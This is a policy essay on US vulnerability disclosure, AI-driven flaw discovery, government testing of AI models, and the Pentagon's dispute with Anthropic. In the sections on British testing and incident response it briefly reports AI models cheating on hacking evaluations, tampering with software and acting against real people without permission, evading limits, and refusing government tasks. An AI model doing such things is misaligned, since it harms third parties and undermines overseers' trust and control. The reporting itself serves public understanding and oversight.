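American officials describe a weakness they think only they can exploit as "nobody but us". The phrase fits the NSA's record of helping to remove weaknesses that a clever rival might discover, while favoring those that required a huge budget or a secret number to exploit. Neither advantage lasted. Searching for a DES key became affordable within about 20 years. The advantage from Dual_EC lasted only six years, until intruders altered the code of Juniper Networks firewalls that used it in 2012 and replaced the constant Q with their own. They could then decrypt the traffic of Juniper's customers, which included American government agencies.

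### How the government decides whether to keep a flaw

The NSA no longer decides alone. Since about 2010 the United States has had a Vulnerabilities Equities Process, and the White House published its rules in November 2017:

1. An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public notifies a secretariat, which the NSA runs.
2. Other agencies have five business days to say whether the flaw concerns them.
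3. Those agencies discuss whether to tell the software's maker, keep the flaw, or do something in between, such as advising users how to protect themselves without revealing the details.
4. A board drawn from ten departments and agencies decides, by majority vote if necessary. The Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security departments have seats, as do the CIA and the Pentagon.
5. If the board chooses disclosure, the maker should normally hear within seven business days. If not, the board reconsiders the flaw every year.

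The board considers how widely people use the affected software, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and what intelligence the government would lose by disclosing it. But an agency can bypass the process if it bought the flaw under a nondisclosure agreement or got it from a foreign partner on similar terms. The process is a White House policy, so a president can change it without Congress.

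There is evidence that the government discloses many software flaws. Jason Healey and Daniel (2026) note in *After the Flood* that the NSA's hackers wanted to report some flaws because they were so dangerous. Daniel helped run the disclosure process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator. In January 2020 the NSA told Microsoft about a serious flaw in the way Windows checks digital signatures, and took public credit for it.

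The published numbers are harder to interpret. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but not how long it had used them before disclosing them. An agency could also reach 91% by reporting trivial flaws and keeping the most useful ones. The government later reported that it had disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, including ten it had previously decided to keep, but it did not publish how many it still held.

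### EternalBlue and WannaCry

EternalBlue was an NSA tool that exploited a flaw in the way Windows computers share files. It could take over a machine across a network without anyone clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported in 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years, and that a former employee compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". Officials had discussed telling Microsoft about the flaw but considered the tool too valuable to give up.

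Then somebody stole it. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began releasing NSA tools in August 2016, and the agency eventually warned Microsoft.

| Date in 2017 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| March 14 | Microsoft releases a repair |
| April 14 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| May 12 | North Korean hackers launch WannaCry, which uses EternalBlue to spread, locks people's files and demands payment |
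| June 27 | Russian military hackers use the same tool in NotPetya |

WannaCry hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. The British government put the cost to the health service at £92 million. The White House estimated the damage from NotPetya at $10 billion worldwide.

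The NSA's defenders can point out that Microsoft's patch had been available for 59 days when WannaCry struck, so the victims were people who had not installed it. But if the agency had reported the flaw years earlier, far fewer unpatched machines would have been left by 2017. The NSA also kept the flaw secret on the assumption that it could keep a secret, and Aschenbrenner's plan for protecting AI models relies on the same assumption.

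Guariglia told Congress about another NSA tool, EpMe. Chinese hackers obtained a copy in 2014, perhaps by capturing it during an NSA attack. They used their version, Jian, until 2017, when Microsoft fixed the flaw it exploited.

### The odds that someone else finds it

Even if nobody steals an attack tool, others may discover the flaw it exploits. Two studies from 2017 tried to measure how often this happens. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND, examined about 200 privately held attack tools and estimated that outsiders found 5.7% of the underlying flaws each year. *Taking Stock*, by Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, used records of more than 4,300 flaws, mostly in browsers and phones, and estimated a yearly rate of 15% to 20%.

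If somebody else has a probability r of finding a flaw in any given year, the probability that they find it within t years is 1 − (1 − r)^t. At a yearly rate of 5.7%, the probability over five years is 1 − 0.943^5 ≈ 25%. At 20%, it is 1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 67%.

The rate also determines how dangerous a flaw can be before it is a mistake to keep it. Call the value of one more year's spying V, and the harm if an enemy finds the flaw H. Keeping it for another year makes sense only if V is greater than r × H, so H must be less than V ÷ r:

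| Yearly rediscovery | Found within five years | Time until the odds reach one half | Keep only if the harm is less than |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5.7% | 25% | 12 years | 18 times a year's intelligence value |
| 20% | 67% | 3 years | 5 times |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 97% | 1 year | Twice |

Neither estimate describes the NSA's collection very well. Ablon and Bogart could see only when a flaw became public, so they would have missed one that a Russian spy found and kept secret. The higher estimate comes from popular products in which many researchers look for flaws to earn rewards, and an agency may specialize in flaws that are harder to find. The arithmetic also treats every rediscovery as harmful, although a maker that finds the flaw will repair it. It also leaves out theft, which is how the NSA lost EternalBlue.

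### Why AI favours disclosure

Guariglia argues that as AI makes flaws easier to find, independent discovery becomes more common, which makes it less valuable to keep a flaw secret and more valuable to fix it promptly. Guariglia gives no numbers, but a hypothetical program with 1,000 flaws that a skilled person could find illustrates the effect. If rivals find 20 of them a year at random, any flaw the NSA is keeping secret has a 2% chance of being found that year. If AI lets rivals find 200 a year, the chance rises to 20%.

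Evidence from 2026 suggests that different searchers find the same flaws. Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, used older commercial models and open-weight ones to rediscover bugs that Anthropic's Mythos had found, according to Lawfare. More than 100 security experts told the government that Mythos was "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, SecurityWeek reported. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* describes a researcher who found new flaws with Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anybody can download. Attackers have these tools too. Google said in a witness statement for the June hearing at which Guariglia spoke that it expected hackers were already exploiting previously unknown flaws with AI's help (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). By September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that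 AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Nobody has published a new yearly rediscovery rate, so the 50% in the table is only an illustration.

The case for reporting flaws is weaker if software contains far more of them than anyone thought. Another Lawfare article points out that removing one flaw from six is a real improvement, while removing one from 6,000 is irrelevant. With that many flaws, two searchers would also seldom find the same one. AI may settle the question, because companies could use it to find and repair flaws so quickly that governments run short of ways into systems, as the cryptographer Matthew Green has argued (reported in Ofonagoro 2026, *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On*). An agency that expects a flaw to be repaired soon gives up less by reporting it, but may also be tempted to use it while it still can.

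Disclosing a flaw helps only if somebody writes a fix and people install it. Rob Joyce, a former head of the NSA's hacking unit who later ran its defensive side, said in September 2025 that "we suck at patching", Cybersecurity Dive reported. Joyce thought big technology companies might keep up with the flaws AI finds but worried about the rest. A published fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, which makes slow installation more dangerous.

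### The release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but gave it only to selected organizations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could fix their software before attackers had a similar tool. Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* put the number of organizations at roughly 50, including Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services. Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years. It also turned flaws in the Firefox browser into 181 working attacks.

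More than 99% of the flaws had no fix on the day of the announcement, according to a letter from lawmakers published by Rep. Latta's office. A private company therefore knew of thousands of secret flaws in other companies' products, at least for a time. Anthropic's policy is to have people check each finding, to tell the software's maintainers first and to publish on a timetable, according to SecPod's *What Happens After Mythos Finds a Vulnerability*. In October, OpenAI published its own five-stage plan, which lets maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first (Zorz, 2026, *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*).

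The programme led to many repairs. Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws it had found with Mythos, and said people could have found them all given more time, The CyberWire reported. The total overstates the danger, because only three of the 271 deserved an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026). Microsoft had more trouble. In April alone, Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important bugs in SharePoint, the company's collaboration software, and a manager described "a mad dash" to catch up, according to a ProPublica investigation republished by Techdirt.

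That is 231 flaws in one product in one month, about six times as many as the whole US government disclosed in fiscal year 2023. A board of officials from ten agencies can't debate flaws individually at that rate. Healey and Daniel think the process must change to handle the coming increase in discovered flaws. One possibility would be to disclose every flaw that AI finds unless an agency can make a strong case for an exception.

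### What the NSA does with it

The NSA was using Mythos Preview by mid-April, although the Pentagon, its parent department, was trying to cut ties with Anthropic (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*). Some of this work was clearly defensive. Senator Mark Warner said the agency had confirmed that, in a controlled exercise, Mythos found flaws within hours in nearly all the classified systems it examined (TechRadar, *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*). In Britain, where the NSA's counterpart also had access, government departments testing frontier models found more than 400 flaws (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons*).

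It is less clear what happened to the flaws the NSA found in commercial products. *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026) reports that the agency tested Mythos on Microsoft's software, but that the officials who described the tests did not say what flaws they found or whether the NSA already knew about them. Microsoft also had Mythos, so it may have found many of the same flaws regardless of what the NSA did.

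In June the Financial Times reported that the NSA was exploring Mythos for offensive operations. According to *Anthropic Deploys Engineers to Support NSA Use of Mythos* (Paganini, 2026), Anthropic had placed about six engineers inside the agency to help, and two people familiar with the arrangement said the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China or Iran. It was unclear whether the NSA was using the model in live operations, according to *Anthropic's Mythos AI Reportedly Enters NSA Offensive Cyber Planning* (Curry, 2026).

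The executive order of June 2 could worsen the conflict. During the voluntary 30-day review, the government has a new model before the developer's other partners do, so the NSA could use it to search Windows for flaws before Microsoft can. The order provides for confidentiality and limits on use to protect the developer, but has no rule about flaws the agency finds in other companies' software. The existing disclosure process, including its exceptions, would presumably apply.

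### The clearinghouse and the cuts at CISA

The same order created a clearinghouse to find and check vulnerabilities and coordinate repairs. The order put the Treasury in charge, in consultation with the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). CISA is the civilian body in the Department of Homeland Security that helps agencies, utilities and hospitals defend themselves.

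The White House launched the vulnerability clearinghouse as "Gold Eagle" on July 14, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), and said it was already receiving reports and setting priorities for repairs, CyberScoop reported. Gold Eagle can't order a company to fix anything. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect the data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programmes, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested funding for it, and warned that hackers might target the sensitive information that the order would concentrate in federal systems. A central list of unrepaired flaws would be much more valuable to them than EternalBlue.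 Experts thought the government's promises were overblown but that the programme could help organizations decide what to repair first (Geller, 2026, *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*).

A company that reports a flaw to Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the NSA advises, may wonder whether the agency will exploit the flaw before a fix is ready. The government could address this concern by promising that nobody will exploit a flaw it receives through Gold Eagle.

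CISA would be the natural body to run the programme, because it does not spy and so would not benefit from leaving a flaw unrepaired. But by June 2026 the Trump administration had cut its staff by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center. CISA had lacked a Senate-confirmed head since Trump returned to office, and the White House wanted to cut its budget by another $700 million. The NSA lost some leaders in a political purge but largely escaped steep cuts. When the White House promoted its AI task force that autumn, CISA was not on it, and experts said the group could have trouble working with the companies that run critical infrastructure (Geller, 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*).

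The administration has therefore given the government more ways to find flaws while weakening CISA, the agency whose main job is getting them fixed. It may not have intended this, since CISA's troubles began before Mythos, but the government now depends more on the NSA as a result.

### Should the same people attack and defend?

There is a good case for keeping attack and defence together. People who break into networks know which flaws matter and which defences hinder them. In 2016, while Joyce was in charge of the NSA's hackers, he gave a public talk on how to keep out hackers like his. Spies also learn which flaws foreign governments are using. DES resisted differential cryptanalysis because its designers already knew about the attack. Few people have these skills, and AI doesn't neatly separate attack from defence either, since both sides can use the same search to find flaws. GAO's *AI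 and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes AI as strengthening both sides.

Dual_EC is the best argument for separating cyber defense from spying. The NSA could influence the standard because the civilian standards body relied on its expertise, and outsiders could not tell whether it was acting as an adviser or a spy. After the Snowden leaks, a panel appointed by President Obama recommended moving the NSA's defensive arm into a separate agency. The NSA instead merged its offensive and defensive staff in 2016, though it set up a new Cybersecurity Directorate three years later. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is also part of a signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, while Germany keeps its cybersecurity office separate from its foreign intelligence service.

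The government could also keep the experts together but have someone else decide what to disclose. The PATCH Act, a 2017 bill that Congress never passed, would have written the disclosure process into law and made the Department of Homeland Security the chair of the board. This would be harder now because the department would depend on CISA's specialists to argue for disclosure, and many of them have left.

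## What happened to public testing of AI models

Critics fear that security agencies crowd out safety work. If so, the effect should appear first in the government bodies that test AI models and publish the results. Two of these bodies grew out of the November 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where Britain launched its AI Safety Institute. The United States set up its own inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department.

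The British institute published its first technical results in May 2024, covering models' abilities in hacking, chemistry and biology, and their performance as agents. By December, the two institutes had jointly published tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 (NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*).

NIST's agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to new models before and after release but, as the Congressional Research Service points out, did not provide for public transparency. Nothing else required the test results to be published, so an official could end public testing in the United States without changing any law.

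### Two changes of name

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI). Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech.

The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", according to CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025). Yet most of the risks he kept on the center's list concerned national security.

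| | Kept | Dropped or played down | Added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United Kingdom | Tests for hacking, chemical and biological dangers and loss of control | Bias and freedom of speech | A team on criminal misuse, with the Home Office |
| United States | Voluntary agreements with developers; unclassified tests for hacking, biological and chemical dangers | Risks to consumers and the labour market | Assessing rivals' models; opposing "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology |

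CAISI's mission also includes focusing on "demonstrable risks". Hacking fits that description well, since a tester can watch a model break into a network, but loss of control does not, because nobody can fully demonstrate it before it happens.

On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order that introduced "super intelligence" as the government's term for AI, including ordinary AI, and agencies have been rewriting their pages to match (Friesen, *What is Super Intelligence?*, a NASA explainer). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, which is the center's third name. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists much the same tasks as in 2025.

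### The testing rules in Executive Order 14409

The June 2026 order sets up the following process:

1. The Treasury, the NSA and CISA develop a classified benchmark of hacking ability and set the score at which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. The NSA director decides whether a particular model qualifies, after consulting White House cyber and science officials, CISA and the Pentagon.
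3. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together.

The order does not mention CAISI, the government's main civilian tester of AI models. It gives the Commerce Department, through NIST's director, a consulting role in designing the process, but does not require the NSA director to consult the department about a particular model. CAISI therefore has no guaranteed say in decisions about individual models.

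Only part of the process is voluntary. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, pointed out that a company can refuse to hand over its model but can't refuse the label, which is based on a benchmark it can't see or contest (Breaking Defense). The government shares its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn why its model qualified. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court.

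The bar on licensing only prevents officials from reading the order's testing section as permission to create a compulsory licence. It doesn't limit their powers under other laws. That same month, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to two models.

### The halt to CAISI's reports

On June 9, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was restricting CAISI and that officials had told it to stop publishing its evaluations of frontier models.

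Hickok called this censorship and saw it as proof that the order's secrecy would spread. When the government judges drugs, vehicles or building projects, it publishes at least some of its criteria or keeps records that courts and journalists can eventually examine. Hickok also made the commercial argument that few foreign governments will trust the NSA to certify the AI they use, and few foreign businesses will want to depend on models that Washington can switch off overnight.

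Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, also objected, though he supported the NSA's role in securing AI. In a letter to two White House officials on June 26, Budd (2026) praised the NSA's expertise but wanted CAISI to work alongside it and to publish "to the extent possible", partly because CAISI's reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products.

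There are good reasons to keep some of a test secret. Secrecy keeps adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect, as Hickok acknowledges, and stops developers from training their models on the answers. A detailed account of how an unreleased model broke into a network might also help someone else break into one.

These reasons for secrecy apply mainly to the test questions and methods, which the government could withhold while still publishing the results. For example, it could announce that a model had passed the threshold for hacking without revealing how it knew. In July, NIST launched a programme that tests AI systems on data it keeps from the public (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

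### What CAISI has published since

CAISI partly resumed publishing within weeks. On July 17 it released a 21-page assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in general ability and a four-month-old Anthropic model in hacking. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping to write cyberattacks. Later that month CAISI and AISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American models in hacking.

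CAISI also publishes guidance. In November it asked for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", or how much a model improves what a person can do (NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026)). An Associated Press investigation that month was therefore too sweeping in saying that the center "has stopped publishing its research". Evaluations of American models do seem to be missing. NIST's list of AI announcements up to early December includes none, though the list may be incomplete.

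Secrecy about methods can't easily explain this pattern, because the GLM-5.2 assessment describes its methods in appendices. A better defence is that American companies share unreleased models in confidence, whereas anyone can download and test an open-weight Chinese model. But CAISI could still publish results after a release, as its predecessor did with o1. The pattern fits national securitization well, since the public learns about weaknesses in the rival country's models but not in its own country's.

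AISI separately estimated in July that GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking. This agrees with CAISI's figure, so CAISI doesn't appear to have skewed that result to favor American companies.

The center is struggling, however. According to an Associated Press investigation carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), the government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and NIST's head is now filling in. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to one of its offices. Critics worry that the White House could alter or suppress findings that embarrass the industry, while others think the connection might bring the center more attention and money. The center gets $10 million a year, about an eighth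 of its British counterpart's budget. In June a House committee unanimously approved a bill that would double that amount and establish the center in law under a name that includes "Security" (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

### An unpublished framework

The White House said it had finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline but would not release it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official said that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the administration would broadcast them to everyone (Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026)).

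Officials went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies on August 4. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Companies that were not invited could not find out which models the rules covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were (Fortune, 2026).

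Most of what the public knows comes from people briefed on the meetings, who spoke to Axios. They said a covered model must be closed, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks, but that the framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. "National-security risks" could include help with biological weapons, which would be broader than the order's hacking test. During a review, the government would store the model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part.

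The framework leaves out open-weight models. A company can withdraw a closed model if somebody finds a dangerous ability after its release, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Testing before release matters most for the models that the framework excludes. The exemption covers American models too, so the administration couldn't fully explain it by saying that the best open-weight models are Chinese and their developers would never volunteer for an NSA review.

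CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the framework was still secret as of September 10. The legal group Protect Democracy requested the records, then sued to get them. The government promptly sent 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. According to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), the pages revealed little beyond the names of two White House technology officials who had taken part in the discussions.

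It is therefore hard to judge how well the framework works. The government was already reviewing models before August. It worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave it early access to a model built for cybersecurity. VandeHei reported in December that the NSA sometimes slows the release of models, which suggests that the reviews have some effect. If so, they may have prevented harm, but the public can't tell whether the NSA delayed the right models or had good reasons for doing so.

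### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump put another intelligence official, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, in charge of AI policy as chair of the new Super Intelligence Force. Its members include Vice President Vance, Treasury Secretary Bessent, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026).

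Its mandate is to protect Americans' interests and to coordinate federal work so that the United States keeps its lead in AI. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organizations, infrastructure operators and AI companies (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). It reports to Trump and the White House chief of staff. By mid-October it was focusing on how to use existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly, according to Gold's *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (2026).

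The force has 120 days to finish its work, ending in early 2027, and had announced no findings by the start of December. Its membership is broader than that of the NSA's review process, and the Federal Trade Commission can enforce consumer-protection law in open court. So having an intelligence chief in charge doesn't by itself mean that the force will work in secret, and a public report would be good evidence that it won't.

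### What Britain kept publishing

Britain's institute has "Security" in its name, close ties to the intelligence world and a director, Adam Beaumont, who came from the intelligence agency GCHQ. It still publishes detailed results about named American models. Its posts for 2026 include hacking tests of Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, a study of whether models would sabotage AI safety research, and a finding that models cheated in all of its hacking evaluations. In September it reported that in simulations GPT-6 Astra tampered with other people's software without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

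On December 1 the institute published results from its hardest simulated company network. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into it unaided in every completed run, at a typical cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute said that it had switched off the models' safeguards, that nobody was defending the network and that a setup mistake had given the models extra access. Readers can use these details to decide how worried to be, which they can't do with a secret designation.

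The institute has also published its own failures. During one of its routine hacking tests, OpenAI and Anthropic models took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations. The institute disclosed this on August 4, the day the White House was showing companies its unpublished framework, and said it would change its testing methods (MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026)). In October it published an analysis of why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had misbehaved. The accident is a reason to test dangerous models in very secure facilities, which security agencies have, but other testers could learn from it only because the institute made it public.

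The British record and CAISI's first year are both strong evidence that treating AI as a security matter need not end public testing. CAISI kept publishing after "Safety" was dropped from its name. One administration chose the halt, in the same week that the White House gave the NSA the decisive role. Security framing probably made that choice easier, because officials could cite national security and did not have to defend the decision in public.

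Two countries are too few to isolate the cause. Britain's institute has much more money and steadier leadership than its American counterpart. Britain also has less reason than the United States to hide the weaknesses of American products, although Google DeepMind is based in London.

American decisions could also harm British testing, which depends on American companies' willingness to share their models. In August it was unclear whether any foreign government would count as a trusted partner under the White House framework. If the US government discouraged companies from giving AISI early access, the public would lose its best source of government test results.

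### Which dangers governments still test for

| Danger | United States | United Kingdom |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hacking | The NSA in secret; CAISI, with recent public results for Chinese models | AISI, with public results |
| Chemical and biological weapons | CAISI | AISI, with public results |
| Loss of control | Mainly voluntary guidance for companies | AISI, with public results |
| Persuasion and fraud | Not among CAISI's listed priorities | AISI, with public results |
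| Discrimination | Not among CAISI's listed priorities | Not a focus of AISI |

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has kept more of its safety work than its change of name from the AI Safety Institute suggested. It still studies whether models can copy themselves, escape from test environments or deceive the people overseeing them. By February 2026, a fund it leads had raised £27 million for alignment research and chosen 60 projects.

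The US government is again addressing loss of control, this time as a cybersecurity problem. In October 2026, three months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, NIST's CAISI, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test AI agents. It covers incidents in which an agent takes significant actions that get around the limits on it, without instructions from its operator or an attacker. The practices include monitoring agents, being able to shut them down, strengthening containment before resuming work, notifying the government and sharing information publicly. The advice is sensible, and the fact that security agencies helped to write it counts against the view that they care only about foreign enemies. But it deals with incidents after a company has built the agent, and doesn't provide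 for an outside test of whether the agent is likely to cause one.

AI ethics scholars have lost more, because neither institute has made discrimination a priority since the renamings. Britain leaves it largely to its equality and data-protection regulators. Some American states have passed laws on algorithmic discrimination, but the Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI against Colorado's, according to the law firm Pillsbury. An American who suspects that a hiring model rejected her because of her sex can't get CAISI or the NSA to test it.

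## Can a company's safety limits survive government pressure?

When a government publishes less about the dangers of AI models, more depends on the limits that companies set for themselves. Two disputes in 2026, both involving Anthropic, tested those limits. Anthropic was an unlikely target because it had supported export controls against China and had sold its Claude models to American intelligence and defence agencies since 2024.

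### Two limits the Pentagon wanted removed

The Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic let the department use Claude to analyze foreign intelligence and hack foreign targets. It did not allow the department to use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could choose and attack a target without a human decision.

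In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two. Amodei told officials that Claude was not yet reliable enough to run weapons, given the harm a mistake might do. On surveillance, he argued that AI made things possible that existing law was not written to address. Guariglia's mosque example shows the problem, because an agency can lawfully buy each record and then have AI combine them.

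In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept that term. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label Congress created with sabotage in mind, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat the same company as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

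Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave some of them six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on March 3.

Other companies accepted the Pentagon's terms. Elon Musk's xAI had already agreed to "all lawful use" for classified work. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the break with Anthropic, saying the contract allowed all lawful purposes but kept limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In an internal memo, Amodei dismissed these safeguards as "safety theater", though he was criticizing a competitor that had just won the business. The limits would satisfy his objection only if they went beyond existing law.

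### The case for leaving military limits to the government

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. On this account, the dispute was mainly over who should decide what Claude should not do, since the two sides mostly agreed on the limits themselves.

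A serious democratic argument for the government's position is that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's chief executive. If every supplier set its own moral rules, officers would have to plan operations around different restrictions in each contract, and a company that changed its mind could weaken the armed forces without anyone having voted for that. Amodei accepted part of this argument, writing in his public refusal that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions.

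The department also had practical worries. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested in December that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. An officer could hardly rely on that mid-operation. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports that Anthropic gave the court identified the operation as the January 3 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. Anthropic called it a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department that he did not object to the operation.

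Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses.

These are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy from another supplier, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch. But they don't justify making a company that sells boots to the military stop using Claude for its accounts.

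The democratic argument is also stronger against Anthropic's limit on surveillance than against its limit on autonomous weapons. A manufacturer usually knows more than its customers about how its product fails, so Anthropic's warning about autonomous weapons deserves weight. Whether the law protects Americans well enough from surveillance is a political question on which Anthropic has no special authority. But Congress is also elected, and it could write either limit into law so that neither Hegseth nor Amodei could waive it.

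### Two courts, two laws

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on April 8 to suspend the designation made under the other law. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage how the military gets AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

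Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing it in public. Her evidence included Hegseth's complaint about a "master class in arrogance" and a four-page memo in which Michael said the risk had grown because Anthropic was behaving in "an increasingly hostile manner through the press". The department had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years without calling them a security risk. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

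The government also had difficulty explaining how Anthropic could sabotage anything. Michael first told the court that the company might shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. But Anthropic's uncontradicted evidence showed that it can't access a model once the department has installed it. Nor can it see what officials ask the model, so it has no technical means of enforcing its two contractual limits. To change Claude, it has to train a new model, which the department and its cloud providers test before using. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. It conceded that Claude was otherwise no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are hard to inspect.

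The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) reached the opposite conclusion on September 25, by two votes to one. The majority thought future versions of Claude were a real concern, because Anthropic trains each new version to follow the company's principles and the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". The judges also noted that Claude had refused tasks from government users more than once. In the example Lin discussed, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

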